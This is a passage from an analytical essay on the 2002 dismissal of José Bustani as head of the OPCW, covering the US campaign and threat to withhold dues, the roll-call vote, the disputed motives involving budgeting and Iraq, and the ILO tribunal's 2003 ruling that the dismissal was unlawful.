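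Douglas Scott, who led the Markland Group, a Canadian disarmament organisation, took a position between the two sides. In a paper for the delegates, he accepted that the Conference could dismiss a Director-General for corruption, for disregarding its directions or those of the Council, or for exceeding the powers of the office. He found none of these among the roughly 30 complaints that the United States had circulated. His view would let the Conference dismiss a corrupt Director-General but not an unpopular one, which avoids the most awkward consequence of each side's case. Scott had to infer these grounds, because the convention does not list them.

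Bustani also argued before the tribunal that the Conference needed the Council's recommendation to dismiss a Director-General, as it did to appoint one. The OPCW replied that the Council had considered only an invitation to resign, so the Conference was not overruling it. Bustani answered that, in that case, the Council had never recommended his dismissal. If the convention did require a recommendation, the 17 votes the United States had won in the Council were too few to make one.

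Delegates could have forced the Conference to decide whether it had the power to dismiss Bustani. Under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013), if a state challenges the Conference's power to adopt a proposal, the Conference must settle the challenge before voting on the proposal. The OPCW's official account of the session, *Report of the First Special Session* (2002), mentions no such challenge. The Conference thus dismissed Bustani without separately deciding whether it had that power.

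### The threat to withhold dues

The United States paid about 22% of the OPCW's budget. In his speech at the opening of the session (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session*, 2002), Bustani put the American share for 2002 at €12 million and said half of it had already arrived, which left about €6 million under immediate threat. He asked the delegates whether this was too high a price for the organisation's independence, and warned that the loss could reach €10 million or €12 million if other governments also refused to pay.

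Accounts differ on how openly the United States threatened not to pay unless Bustani left. Bustani wrote that it made the threat publicly, while an OPCW official told Brugger that the threats were implicit.

The OPCW could not easily ignore either kind. It had carried out only 200 of the 293 inspections planned for 2001, according to Tregonning (2002), in *CWC Report*. Brugger reported speculation that some governments supported the motion to protect the OPCW's income. If so, the threat influenced states as well as the Director-General. The voting record cannot confirm this, because a government that feared losing American money would have voted the same way as one that thought Bustani a bad manager.

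The United States would not have lost its vote by withholding the money. Its limit under the two-year rule on arrears was probably around €24 million. Bustani put its existing arrears at €1.6 million, so another €6 million unpaid would still have left it well below the limit.

Tregonning found that on 15 May, 23 days after the vote, the United States paid the rest of its 2002 contribution. It also paid almost half of what it owed for the OPCW's inspections of American chemical weapons and former production sites. An American official had told Brugger that the United States would help the OPCW recover under new leadership, partly by paying its arrears faster. This suggests that the money depended on Bustani's departure, although American diplomats had worded the threat carefully.

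### The vote of 22 April

Delegations from 113 of the 145 member states attended the session in The Hague. Mahley accused Bustani of mismanagement but said he would not go into particular instances, and some delegations reportedly booed him. Bustani denied the charges and blamed the campaign on his insistence on treating all members equally. The chairman, Heinrich Reimann of Switzerland, deferred the vote for the required 24 hours while he looked for a consensus.

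Three ambassadors calculated that the dismissal would cost the OPCW €217,335.12. They consulted the OPCW's staff regulations to do so, although the OPCW later told the tribunal that those regulations did not apply to its Director-General.

The Conference voted by roll-call, so each delegation had to state its vote in front of the others, including the United States, which paid 22% of the budget. Forty-eight states voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against (Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia) and 43 abstained. Gabon and Ukraine were absent. Some early news reports gave the result as 48 to 6 because they left out Belarus.

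The 48 votes were 87% of the 55 votes cast for or against, comfortably more than the required two-thirds. They were 49% of the 98 states that voted or abstained, and 33% of the OPCW's members. The OPCW's two governing bodies count abstentions so differently that each would have reached the opposite result under the other's rule:

| | Executive Council, March | Conference, 22 April |
|---|---|---|
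| In favour | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Votes needed under its own rule | 28 of 41 members | 37 of 55 votes cast |
| Votes needed under the other body's rule | 15 of 22 votes cast | 97 of 145 members |
| Result | Not adopted | Adopted |

Before the session, Bustani's office gave conflicting accounts of the Conference's voting rule for dismissal. His assistant Gordon Vachon told reporters on 9 April that dismissal needed two-thirds of the whole membership, which would have been 97 votes. Bustani had described the rule correctly a week earlier, in a letter to the foreign ministers of states outside the Council. He warned them that an abstention would help the motion to dismiss him, and that governments wanting him to stay would have to vote against it.

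The abstaining states could have saved Bustani. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, so with 48 in favour, 25 votes against would have defeated it. Seven states voted against, and 18 of the 43 that abstained could have changed the result by joining them.

Those 18 votes could have come from Latin America and Africa. No Latin American state voted for the dismissal, but nine abstained, leaving only Cuba and Mexico on Brazil's side in the region. Thirteen African states also abstained. France abstained, while the other 14 members of the European Union voted in favour.

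By abstaining, a government could avoid openly opposing either Washington or Brazil. The 43 abstainers and the seven members who voted against together outnumbered the supporters, but some abstainers may have thought that Bustani should go and objected only to the way it was being done. The rule required little active support. If a majority of members had attended and only the same seven had voted against, 14 votes in favour would have been enough.

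### Arrears and the missing votes

Thirteen of the states that attended do not appear in the record of the vote, even as absent. They are Armenia, Benin, Bolivia, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, El Salvador, Gambia, Georgia, Ghana, Guinea, Moldova, Nicaragua and Paraguay. They had probably lost their votes because of unpaid dues. On the day of the vote, the Conference took note of a list of states with two years of arrears, and its report cites the rule that suspends their voting rights. Even if all 13 had voted against the dismissal, there would have been only 20 votes against it, too few to block it.

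Brazilian newspapers alleged on 22 April that the United States had agreed to pay other countries' arrears in return for their support. A State Department official said the next day that there was "absolutely nothing" to the stories and that Washington had given nobody money for this purpose. Disarmament Diplomacy found that several states did reportedly pay what they owed in the days or hours before the vote.

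Late payments are weak evidence for the allegation, because any government that wanted to take part had a reason to pay in time, whichever way it meant to vote. Moldova's absence from the voting record also counts somewhat against it. Moldova co-sponsored the motion, and if it lost its vote because of arrears, the United States had failed to help one of its most reliable supporters. Washington also did not need to buy votes in favour. With seven states against, the motion would still have passed if 34 of its 48 supporters had abstained. Payments to keep other states from voting against it could have mattered more, but the newspapers' allegation was about buying support.

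### After the vote

The dismissal took effect immediately. Gee, the deputy whose post Bustani had allegedly offered to an American, took charge of the Secretariat. On 24 April the Conference decided to meet again by 10 June to appoint a successor. It missed that date because the Latin American and Caribbean states, which many had expected to supply the next Director-General, announced in late May that they would not nominate a candidate.

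The OPCW then invited all its members to nominate candidates. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Slovakia each nominated one but withdrew their nominations when Argentina proposed the diplomat Rogelio Pfirter. The Council recommended Pfirter on 16 July, and the Conference appointed him by acclamation to a four-year term on 25 July. Six days earlier, Bustani had filed his complaint with the tribunal in Geneva.

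## Was Bustani removed for mismanagement or for his approach to Iraq?

There is good evidence for both explanations. The OPCW had budgeted badly for years, and large contributors complained to Bustani about it months before he planned to send inspectors to Iraq. But Iraq was also among the complaints the United States circulated in March 2002. A former American official later said Iraq was the deciding factor for John Bolton, the Under Secretary of State who ran the campaign against Bustani.

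### The American charges

In early March 2002 the United States gave member states a paper listing about 30 complaints. The State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, later summarised them as financial mismanagement, a demoralised staff and "ill-considered initiatives".

In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002) told delegates that the OPCW had overspent in 2000 and managed its money poorly since. He said the Council had struggled to get accurate information about the crisis. He also accused Bustani of disdain for the Council, arbitrary treatment of staff and budget requests that governments would never accept. Mahley conceded that the financial trouble was not all Bustani's fault, but said management had come up at almost all of the Council's 28 sessions, so Bustani could hardly claim to be surprised.

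The "initiatives" included Bustani's approach to Iraq, his offer of OPCW expertise against terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and his plans to help states attacked with chemical weapons. The United States also objected to his efforts to raise more money for cooperation with developing countries. Bustani answered the charges in a 61-paragraph document, which the OPCW circulated shortly before the special session.

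### The deficit and the auditors

The OPCW's budget counted expected payments for inspecting weapons sites as income. Bustani said the 2000 deficit arose because one state with chemical weapons fell behind in destroying them. The planned inspections did not take place, so the OPCW could not bill for them. According to Bustani, the Conference accepted this explanation in May 2001 and set the previous year's surplus against the deficit.

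Bustani blamed the member states for the cuts that followed. He said the United States had insisted on too small a budget and several governments had paid late. About €3.6 million of the income due for 2001 came too late to spend, and under the financial rules the OPCW would have to return it to its members.

Bustani also said that the OPCW's auditors had never reported mismanagement. He told the Conference that their forthcoming report gave the 2001 accounts "a perfectly clean bill of health", according to the text published by the OPCW. He added that Americans nominated by their government had run the organisation's finances since 1993.

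The General Accounting Office, the US Congress's audit agency, examined the budgets later that year. Its report *Chemical Weapons* (2002) put the deficit for 2000 at more than $2.8 million and found that the Secretariat had overestimated its income every year since 1997. The Secretariat had counted on contributions from 30 states that had paid nothing for at least two years, and had underestimated staff costs from 2000 onwards. The OPCW's financial advisory body concluded in 2001 that the Secretariat had known about the shortfall in 2000 and should have managed its spending more carefully.

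These findings weaken Bustani's appeal to the auditors. An organisation can account for all its money and still budget badly, and the external auditor had been asking for more realistic budgets since 1998.

The GAO's findings suggest that member states also contributed to the OPCW's budget problems. By June 2002, they owed more than $2 million for inspections of weapons sites, including $1.4 million owed by the United States. The State Department told the GAO that states with chemical weapons had collectively overstated their destruction plans by 30% or more, which inflated the OPCW's forecasts. The Secretariat would have needed the Conference's approval to leave unpaid contributions out of the budget. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, Douglas Scott of the Markland Group attributed about a quarter of the American complaints to an inadequate budget, for which he largely blamed the United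 States.

Bustani said the American grievances had come as a surprise, but the British record makes this hard to believe. A minister said in an answer in Hansard on 21 May 2002 that Britain's ambassador and other major contributors had protested to Bustani on 23 February 2001 about cuts to inspections. The minister said that on 6 April a similar group asked him for assurances that he had corrected "evident shortcomings" in financial controls. Britain had voted to dismiss Bustani and had an interest in showing that its complaints were old. But the minister gave exact dates for meetings that several governments attended, so a false account would have been easy to expose.

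### Staff, the Council and "punitive" inspections

Bustani accepted that morale was sometimes low. He attributed it to unstable funding, the lack of a pension fund and a limit on service that left staff with little prospect of promotion. He said turnover among staff on fixed-term contracts was 8% in 2001, compared with the 15% assumed in the budget.

He also pointed out that staff had taken only 14 cases to the ILO tribunal in four and a half years, compared with 68 at the World Health Organization, but the WHO had a far larger staff, so the comparison does not help him. The OPCW had also lost six of the ten cases decided by then, although Bustani said that four of the ten concerned policies set by the Conference.

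No independent body checked the complaints about staff. The GAO had planned a full review of the OPCW's management, but the State Department and the OPCW restricted its access when it visited The Hague in May 2002, after Bustani had left. The GAO could not meet the internal oversight office or assess how the OPCW treated its personnel. The United States had already rejected Bustani's offer of an independent inquiry, which could have examined the same questions while he was still in office.

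Bustani replied that the Council's own members had caused the deadlock. At one session they took five decisions and deferred 27. He admitted that he had objected to distributing a document on inspection planning, because he thought it would help governments predict when inspectors might arrive. A Director-General has good reason to prevent such predictions, but Council members could also have seen his objection as contempt.

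The most serious charge was that Bustani had threatened "punitive" inspections of industrial sites in five states that had complained to him. Brugger reported that this charge appeared in the American paper. The State Department declined to give details, according to an Associated Press report in the Southeast Missourian (2002).

Bustani replied that he could not choose the sites, because every inspection plan needed the signatures of three other senior officials, including his deputy. In March 2001 he decided to carry out 25 industry inspections within two months, but said his only aim was to complete as many as possible. The one change to the plan reduced the number in the United States. The March decision came weeks after the contributors' protest in February, so they may have seen it as retaliation. The signature requirement Bustani described would have made a threat difficult to carry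 out, but he could still have made one.

Bustani told the Conference that his critics were describing equal treatment as bias. He insisted that inspectors should have the same access in every country. He and his aides believed that disputes over inspections of American chemical plants had contributed to the campaign against him.

### What Iraq's membership would have meant

UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 after a dispute with its government. Bustani wanted Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and suggested to the Security Council that this could help end the impasse. He argued that a Council resolution already called on Iraq to join and that the Conference had told him to seek universal membership.

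As a member, Iraq would have had to declare any chemical weapons, destroy them and admit OPCW inspectors. Other members could have requested short-notice inspections anywhere in the country. But Iraq would have gained a vote in the Conference, where the United States has no veto.

The United States had grounds for objecting to Bustani's approach to Iraq even if it was not planning a war. In its paper, it accused him of trying to impose the OPCW and the convention's "limitations" on a matter for the Security Council, which had given its own inspectors in Iraq wider powers than OPCW inspectors have. Iraq could have joined the convention and then argued that the wider inspections were no longer necessary.

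Bustani believed that Washington had another reason for removing him. He gave his account to the New York Times in October 2013, in an article the Star-Advertiser republished as *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. He said that Iraq and Libya had indicated in late 2001 that they wanted to join the OPCW, and that its inspectors were planning to visit Iraq in late January 2002. When he told several governments about the plan, it "caused an uproar in Washington". His experts had told him that Iraq no longer had chemical weapons, and he thought an inspection would make that obvious and "completely nullify the decision to invade".

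This probably overstates what an inspection could have achieved. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, and the United States invaded the following March anyway. But American officials could have wanted to avoid an awkward inspection even if it would not have stopped the war.

### Bolton's role and the American denial

Bustani's dispute with Bolton began before the plans for Iraq. He said that Bolton telephoned him in June 2001 and tried, "in a menacing tone", to interfere in decisions that belonged to the Director-General. According to Bustani, Bolton wanted him to overlook some results of inspections in the United States and to hire particular Americans.

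In March 2002, just before the Council met, Bolton went to The Hague to demand Bustani's resignation. Bustani said that Bolton gave him 24 hours to resign or "face the consequences". In 2013, Bolton confirmed the confrontation but said he had offered Bustani "a gracious and dignified exit". Bustani had told the Conference in 2002 that he could have had a "dignified" departure, so both men describe such an offer and differ mainly over whether Bolton threatened him.

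The best testimony about Bolton's motive comes from Avis Bohlen, a career diplomat who was one of his deputies at the time. She spoke to the Associated Press for an investigation that the Sun Journal published in 2005, while the Senate was considering Bolton for ambassador to the UN. Bohlen said the idea of removing Bustani had come from others, but Bolton "leaped on it enthusiastically" and took charge. She said it was the Iraq initiative that "made Bolton decide he had to go."

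Bohlen, who worked closely with Bolton, later said others besides him believed Bustani had "stepped over some lines" on Iraq and other matters. But she did not say Bolton feared an inspection would find nothing. He may simply have objected to an international official acting on Iraq without consulting Washington.

Ralph Earle, an American arms negotiator who had worked in the same bureau, told the Associated Press that Bustani managed the OPCW badly and "had a big ego". He and Bohlen agreed that recruiting new members was part of Bustani's job, but they thought he should have consulted Washington first.

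Others had less direct knowledge of American decisions. Bob Rigg, a former OPCW editor, said the United States feared the OPCW would not produce the findings Washington wanted. He had resigned over Bustani's treatment, and in openDemocracy's *International law or US hegemony* he presented the Iraq motive as fact without citing evidence from inside the US government. Heinrich Reimann, who had chaired the special session, said only that this explanation "could be the case".

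Celso Lafer, Brazil's foreign minister in 2002, recalled that Colin Powell told him in a private meeting that people in the administration did not want Bustani to stay. Lafer believed they wanted to act without multilateral constraints, but he did not attribute that explanation to Powell.

American officials denied from the start that Bustani's removal was connected with Iraq. When a reporter asked Boucher about it on 20 March 2002, he said only that the issue was how the organisation operated. Nine days later an unnamed State Department official dismissed as "silly" Bustani's claim that Washington wanted him out because it planned to invade Iraq. In 2003 Bolton called Iraq "completely irrelevant" to Bustani's responsibilities. His office had accused Bustani a year earlier, in its paper, of seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq. Bolton's remark fits that accusation, but it does not make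 Iraq irrelevant to the dismissal.

Bolton told the New York Times in 2013 that Bustani "made that argument after we invaded", referring to the claim that Bustani was removed for his approach to Iraq. Bolton was wrong about the timing, because a State Department official was already rebutting the claim a year before the invasion.

### Powell's praise and the deputy's post

In February 2001 Powell had written to Bustani and called the OPCW's accomplishments "very impressive". Mahley later argued privately that Powell had praised the organisation and carefully avoided praising Bustani. The words Bustani quoted are consistent with that. However, in a letter to Powell, Bustani also thanked him for supporting his efforts to recruit "countries of proliferation concern", and Powell could have corrected him. So in early 2001 the administration seems to have approved of recruiting such countries in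 general, whatever it thought of recruiting Iraq.

Mahley gave his reading of the letter at a meeting with American employees of the OPCW on 18 March 2002. Mills (2002), in *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members*, informal notes sent the same day, recorded Mahley's reasons for removing Bustani. They included mismanagement of money and staff, self-aggrandisement, anti-Americanism and seeking a role outside the OPCW's mandate. The last may have referred to Iraq, but Mills did not name it. Mills also described Mahley's anger that Bustani had given a Russian official some of the duties of John Gee, the Australian deputy. Mahley also said that the United States was prepared to "bring the Organization down".

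An American official told Brugger that Bustani's attempt to remove his deputy, Gee, was the final straw, whereas Bohlen said Iraq was the decisive issue for Bolton. Different parts of the US government may have lost patience with Bustani for different reasons. Bustani denied sidelining Gee and listed the committees Gee chaired and the inspection documents that needed Gee's signature.

On 5 April, Bustani reportedly offered to let Washington choose an American deputy. Mahley objected that this ignored the convention's requirement to appoint staff for their competence. He also made the less principled complaint that an American deputy would have been "marginalized and ignored".

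If Bustani's offer to appoint an American deputy was genuine, he thought it might satisfy Washington. That belief is hard to reconcile with a dispute solely about Iraq. But the United States turned down the post, so it wanted more than a senior job for an American.

Trevor Findlay, who directed VERTIC, a London research organisation on treaty verification, blamed both sides. He called the American campaign "ham fisted" and criticised the United States for not paying its dues. But he thought the OPCW's management and transparency were inadequate, and that Bustani's "unseemly struggle" to stay had done further damage. Findlay was responding to a newspaper article he considered one-sided, which portrayed the campaign as a coup to clear the way for war.

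### What the evidence shows about motive

The documents from 2001 and 2002 are the strongest evidence. They show that the complaints about money were partly justified, that some predated the planned inspections in Iraq, and that the United States openly objected to Bustani's approach to Iraq before the vote. None of them shows an American official arguing that Bustani had to be removed because inspections would weaken the case for war.

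Later testimony partly fills that gap. Bohlen's account, given three years after the event, is good evidence that Iraq was decisive for Bolton, but weaker evidence about the rest of the US government.

The claim that Washington feared inspectors would find no chemical weapons in Iraq is inferred mainly from timing. American diplomats first asked Brazil to recall Bustani in late January 2002, when he said his inspectors were due to visit Iraq. The timing is suggestive, but the OPCW was also in financial crisis then.

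Mahley's speech to the Conference on 23 April, the day after the vote, suggests that the two explanations overlap. Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal* (2002) quotes him as saying that a Director-General serves at the "pleasure" of the member states and should not "free-lance on controversial issues". By that standard, approaching Iraq without consulting Washington was itself bad management.

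Poor budgeting alone does not easily explain why the United States refused an inquiry and risked the organisation's collapse to remove a man with three years left to serve. On balance, the financial complaints probably helped Washington win support from other governments, while Iraq gave Bolton a reason to act quickly. Scott had found no complaint, sincere or not, that could legally justify dismissal, and the ILO tribunal later criticised the stated reasons as vague.

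### The OPCW under Pfirter

The OPCW's financial problems continued after Bustani's removal. *New OPCW Head Appointed* (Gordon, 2002) reports that in August 2002 Gee called the organisation's financial position "precarious" and blamed late payments by the states with chemical weapons. Rogelio Pfirter, the Argentine diplomat appointed that July, made adequate funding for 2003 one of his priorities. Boucher predicted that Pfirter would do "an excellent job".

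By October the Secretariat had stopped relying on contributions from states in arrears when it planned its spending, cut its forecasts of inspection income by 30%, and begun sending out bills faster. The GAO welcomed these steps but found no comprehensive plan, and warned of a possible $5.2 million deficit for the year. The United States was also providing $2 million in extra funding and trying to pay its inspection bills sooner. Because Washington had changed its own behaviour, any later improvement cannot show how much of the financial trouble had been Bustani's fault.

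Rigg predicted a "slow and lingering death" for the OPCW and thought Iraq and Libya would never join. Libya joined in 2004 and Iraq in 2009, both while Pfirter was in office. Membership grew from 145 states at Bustani's dismissal to 183 by April 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008).

The OPCW's language moved somewhat closer to Western priorities. *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a review from the Indian research institute IDSA, found that the word "nonproliferation" began to appear regularly in OPCW documents during Pfirter's tenure. Some members associated the word with a Western push for trade controls that could reduce cooperation on peaceful chemistry. Bustani had also expected the OPCW to turn to nonproliferation once the world's stockpiles were destroyed, but he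 wanted it to promote peaceful chemistry too.

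## What did the tribunal decide in 2003, and what did the ruling change?

The ILO Administrative Tribunal ruled on 16 July 2003 that the OPCW had dismissed José Bustani unlawfully. The tribunal set aside the Conference's vote of April 2002, holding that states which appoint an executive head for a fixed term may not cut that term short at will. Bustani had not asked for his job back, so he won compensation and his successor, Rogelio Pfirter, stayed in office.

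The judges worked entirely from documents. Bustani and the OPCW exchanged written arguments until the end of March 2003, and neither asked for a hearing, so nobody questioned American officials about why they had wanted him removed. Iraq does not appear in the judgment.

### Whether the Director-General was staff

The OPCW first argued that the tribunal could not hear the case. In 1997 it had accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction over complaints from its staff, but it said that a Director-General was not a staff member. Its own rules gave the argument some support. The staff regulations put staff under the Director-General's authority, and the staff rules covered people whom the Director-General had appointed. As Director-General, Bustani did not fit either description.

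The ILO Administrative Tribunal looked beyond those rules. Its statute allows "officials" to bring complaints, and the judges considered the Director-General, as head of the Secretariat, to be the OPCW's foremost official. The OPCW's headquarters agreement with the Netherlands also counts the Director-General among the officials. The judges accepted that an agreement with the host country could not extend their jurisdiction, but they took it as evidence of what the OPCW normally meant by "official". Bustani also received benefits under the same staff regulations as his senior colleagues.

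The judges then considered paragraph 46 of Article VIII, which forbids "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff" to take instructions from governments. The word "other" implies that the Director-General is a member of the staff. The judges concluded that Bustani was an international civil servant and could bring a case as one. Bustani had also cited paragraph 46 in 2002 as his reason for refusing to resign.

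The OPCW also argued from UNESCO's example. In 1999 UNESCO realised that neither its rules nor its Director-General's contract named a court for disputes with him, so it added a clause giving the ILO tribunal jurisdiction. Bustani's letters of appointment and renewal had no such clause. The OPCW said he therefore had no right to use the tribunal, and cited an earlier ruling that parties must choose the tribunal expressly if it would not otherwise have jurisdiction.

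The tribunal held that it already had jurisdiction over Bustani's case through its statute and the OPCW's 1997 acceptance of its jurisdiction, so the parties did not need to agree to it again. UNESCO had sensibly removed any doubt on this point, but an organisation's failure to do the same did not bar its head from bringing a case.

This part of the judgment is open to some criticism, because the OPCW had probably not been thinking of its Director-General when it accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction over "staff". But the OPCW's position would have left Bustani with no court to hear his case. The organisation suggested that he could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration, all of which would have needed its cooperation just after it had dismissed him.

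### Whether the vote was too political to review

The OPCW's staff may appeal only against administrative decisions. The organisation argued that a vote by its highest body, taken for political reasons, was not an administrative decision. It relied on an earlier case in which the tribunal had declined to rule on a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's main conference because that conference was the union's legislature.

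The tribunal found that the older case did not apply. The judges held that a decision to end one official's appointment early is administrative, "even if it is based on political considerations". They judged the vote by its effect, which was to end an employment contract, so it made no difference that the Conference had cast it or that many governments had been thinking about American money or relations with Brazil.

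This is a strong argument. If a vote of the member states were always beyond review, an organisation could avoid the tribunal in any awkward case by asking its governing body to dismiss the official. The International Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 1954, when it advised that the UN General Assembly had to honour awards to dismissed American staff.

### Why Bustani could skip the internal appeal

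Bustani had not used the OPCW's internal appeal before going to Geneva, and the judges called this a "more delicate" question than the others.

Both sides agreed that the appeal procedure did not suit a dismissed Director-General, because his successor would have made the final decision. Only the Conference could have reversed its vote, and nobody expected it to. The OPCW argued that the tribunal therefore could not hear the case, but the judges ruled that he could come to them directly, because a procedure unsuited to his case could not deprive an international civil servant of access to a court.

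The judges added that the OPCW's staff rules allowed direct appeals anyway. But the rule they cited, quoted in a footnote, lets a staff member bypass the internal appeal "in agreement with the Director-General", and they did not explain who had agreed in Bustani's case. Their conclusion does not depend on the rule, since their main point was that he had no other remedy.

### Why the dismissal was unlawful

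On the merits, the judges rejected some of Bustani's arguments. They found that the OPCW had called the special session correctly, and they accepted the United States' position that the Conference has broad powers to deal with problems in the Secretariat. But they called the reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague", as the Conference's decision mentioned only a "lack of confidence". The judges were willing to assume that the majority had meant to endorse the American charges of mismanagement, but the Conference had never adopted those charges as its own findings.

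The tribunal then set out the principle for which lawyers remember the case, that the independence of international civil servants protects their organisations as well as the officials themselves. For an executive head, appointment for a limited term provides part of that protection. If the appointing states had "unfettered discretion" to end the appointment, the head would be exposed to pressure and political change. The judges considered this incompatible with the principles on which international organisations work, and cited paragraphs 46 and 47 of Article VIII as the OPCW's own statement of those principles.

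A limited term can protect an official because its end date is fixed, so a government that dislikes a report has to wait until then to replace the official. An official whose job ends in 2005 does still have to think about what comes next.

The judges said that dismissing a Director-General might exceptionally be justified for grave misconduct. But because such a dismissal is a punishment, the official must first be able to mount an effective defence "before an independent and impartial body". Bustani had "no procedural guarantee", so the OPCW had broken his contract and the general principles of international civil service law.

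This sets a high standard, since Bustani had circulated a long written reply to the charges and addressed the Conference before the vote. But he had no neutral body to weigh his reply. The state that had drawn up the charges could vote on them, as could the motion's other sponsors. The independent inquiry that Bustani had offered would have come much closer to what the judges required.

The result is close to Douglas Scott's view that the Conference could dismiss a Director-General for wrongdoing but not for unpopularity. It is less absolute than the Legal Adviser's opinion.

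Lawyers could still disagree about how far the ruling goes. On a narrow reading, the Conference's mistake was procedural, and it could dismiss a future Director-General for loss of confidence if an impartial panel had first examined the reasons. The phrase "unfettered discretion" gives this reading some support, because it suggests that a more limited discretion might be acceptable. On a broader reading, loss of confidence is never sufficient grounds for dismissal. The broader reading fits the text better, since grave misconduct is the only justification the judges mentioned. An impartial panel would also have little to investigate, because confidence is lost whenever enough governments say it is.

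On the broader reading, only misconduct would justify removing a Director-General, so the person with the most responsibility would also be the hardest to remove for doing the job badly. The OPCW can end the contracts of its other staff for poor work or ill health. The judges said nothing about a Director-General who is honest but incompetent, or too ill to work and unwilling to resign.

### What the tribunal left undecided

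The tribunal ruled for Bustani because the Conference had no right to dismiss him in that way. Having found the dismissal unlawful, it did not examine his other arguments. It also did not decide whether the American charges were true, so the judgment does not clear him of budgeting badly or mistreating staff.

The judges also did not rule on his claim that the Conference had misused its authority by giving in to the American threat to withhold money. A ruling could have mattered to every organisation with one dominant contributor, because it would have addressed whether a threat to the budget can make a vote by member states unlawful.

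The judges nevertheless described events in terms unflattering to the United States. They wrote that the Conference had felt bound to end the appointment at the "insistent request" of that country. This is at most a finding of fact, though *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232* (Stanič, 2004), a comment for the American Society of International Law, treats it as a finding of the tribunal. The judges attached no legal consequence to it, and states are free to press for a vote.

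Stanič also compares Bustani with Robert Watson, the American scientist who lost the chair of the UN's climate panel a few days before the OPCW dismissed Bustani. Watson failed to win another term after his own government stopped supporting him. The principle in Bustani's case would not have protected Watson, because it covers only a term that has already begun.

The ruling also left open whether the Conference needs a recommendation from the Executive Council before it can dismiss a Director-General. Even after a proper inquiry into a corrupt Director-General, a future Conference would not know whether 14 members of the Council could block the dismissal by withholding their votes.

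### The bill

The tribunal ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani what he would have earned up to 12 May 2005, when his second term was due to end. This excluded his representation allowance (money for official entertaining), and the OPCW could deduct anything it had already paid him on his departure. The tribunal also awarded him €5,000 in costs and €50,000 in moral damages (compensation for harm other than lost income). He had asked for €1 million in moral damages and promised to give it to the OPCW's technical assistance programme for developing countries, and the judges said he could use the €50,000 as he wished.

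The judgment gives a formula for the lost earnings but no total. Pfirter's pay indicates the scale. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002), adopted that July, set the net base salary at $142,813 a year for someone with dependants and $127,000 for someone without. Over the three years and 20 days Bustani had left to serve, that comes to between about $390,000 and $436,000. Cost-of-living payments and other benefits would have added to this, but even if they doubled it, the whole bill would have been around €1 million at the exchange rates of the time.

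The bill of roughly €1 million was well above the three ambassadors' estimate of €217,335, but only about a sixth of the roughly €6 million in American contributions under immediate threat in April 2002. On these figures, the OPCW would have protected those contributions by paying the smaller sum later. The United States would have covered about 22% of the bill, or some €220,000, through its normal share of the budget.

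The damages compensated Bustani fairly well for his lost salary, but they did little to protect the independence that the judges had called essential. Paying damages on this scale is unlikely to deter a large contributor from voting the same way again.

Bustani did not ask to be reinstated, so the tribunal did not have to consider that stronger remedy. By July 2003 Pfirter had been in office for almost a year, under an appointment nobody had challenged. Reinstating Bustani would have given the OPCW two Directors-General with valid claims to one post and required him to work with 48 governments that had voted to dismiss him.

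### The Conference's response

The ruling came up late on the last day of the Conference's next regular session, in October 2003, according to part of an American diplomatic cable reproduced in *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* on the New Zealand news site Scoop. The Conference told the OPCW's lawyers to negotiate a settlement with Bustani. If the talks failed, the organisation reserved the right to ask the tribunal to reconsider the amount of material damages.

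Brazil refused to associate itself with this plan. Its representative said that international law required the OPCW to carry out the tribunal's awards immediately, and strongly implied that the organisation was breaking the law by delaying. Canada was worried about whether the tribunal should have heard the case but did not block the decision. The American ambassador, Eric Javits, replied that it would be "premature and imprudent" to pay before the OPCW had explored every option, including lower damages.

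On 20 October, the day the session opened, Bustani asked the ILO Administrative Tribunal to enforce its judgment. The tribunal's statute allows such requests. Javits told the Conference that the request was rash.

The OPCW could dispute the sum but had little basis for disputing the principle. The plan that the Conference approved concerned only the amount, and in that sense the states accepted that they had lost. But the dispute also showed how much a winning complainant depends on the losing side to pay, because a tribunal can't enforce its own rulings. The governments that had to release the money included those that had voted for the dismissal.

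### Employee or political leader?

Some international lawyers objected that the judges had focused too narrowly on Bustani's status as an employee. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, a casenote in the *International Organizations Law Review*, points out that an executive head is both an employee and the holder of a "constitutional" office, with powers that form part of the organisation's structure. It finds that the tribunal treated Bustani as an employee as far as possible and only occasionally considered his wider role.

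When the judges decided that Bustani could sue, they stressed what he had in common with other staff. But unlike an inspector, a Director-General negotiates with foreign ministers, proposes the budget and decides whether to encourage Iraq to join the convention, and needs the cooperation of governments to do these things.

This leads easily to the argument that member states must be able to remove a head they no longer trust, much as a parliament can remove a prime minister. The OPCW came close to this argument when it told the tribunal that lack of confidence was an exceptional circumstance because it endangered the work of the whole organisation. Paragraph 46 of the convention gives the argument some support by making the Director-General responsible to the Conference and the Council. The judges quoted that phrase without asking what the responsibility entails.

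Bustani answered that neither the convention nor the rules of the two bodies provide for a vote of no confidence. Countries that allow a parliament to bring down a government normally write the procedure into law, so that everyone who takes office knows the terms. The states that wrote the convention could have done the same, but they gave the Director-General a four-year term instead.

The political nature of the job can also be a reason for more protection. Governments have more reason to threaten an official who decides how thoroughly to inspect their chemical plants than one who manages the payroll. Making the head of an organization easier to dismiss because the job is political would weaken protection for the officials most likely to be threatened.

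Member states also have some control over the Director-General between appointments. They set the budget, can adopt decisions that the Director-General must carry out, and can refuse a second term. But these controls work slowly, and a Director-General who loses the trust of most governments in the first year could paralyse the organisation for another three.

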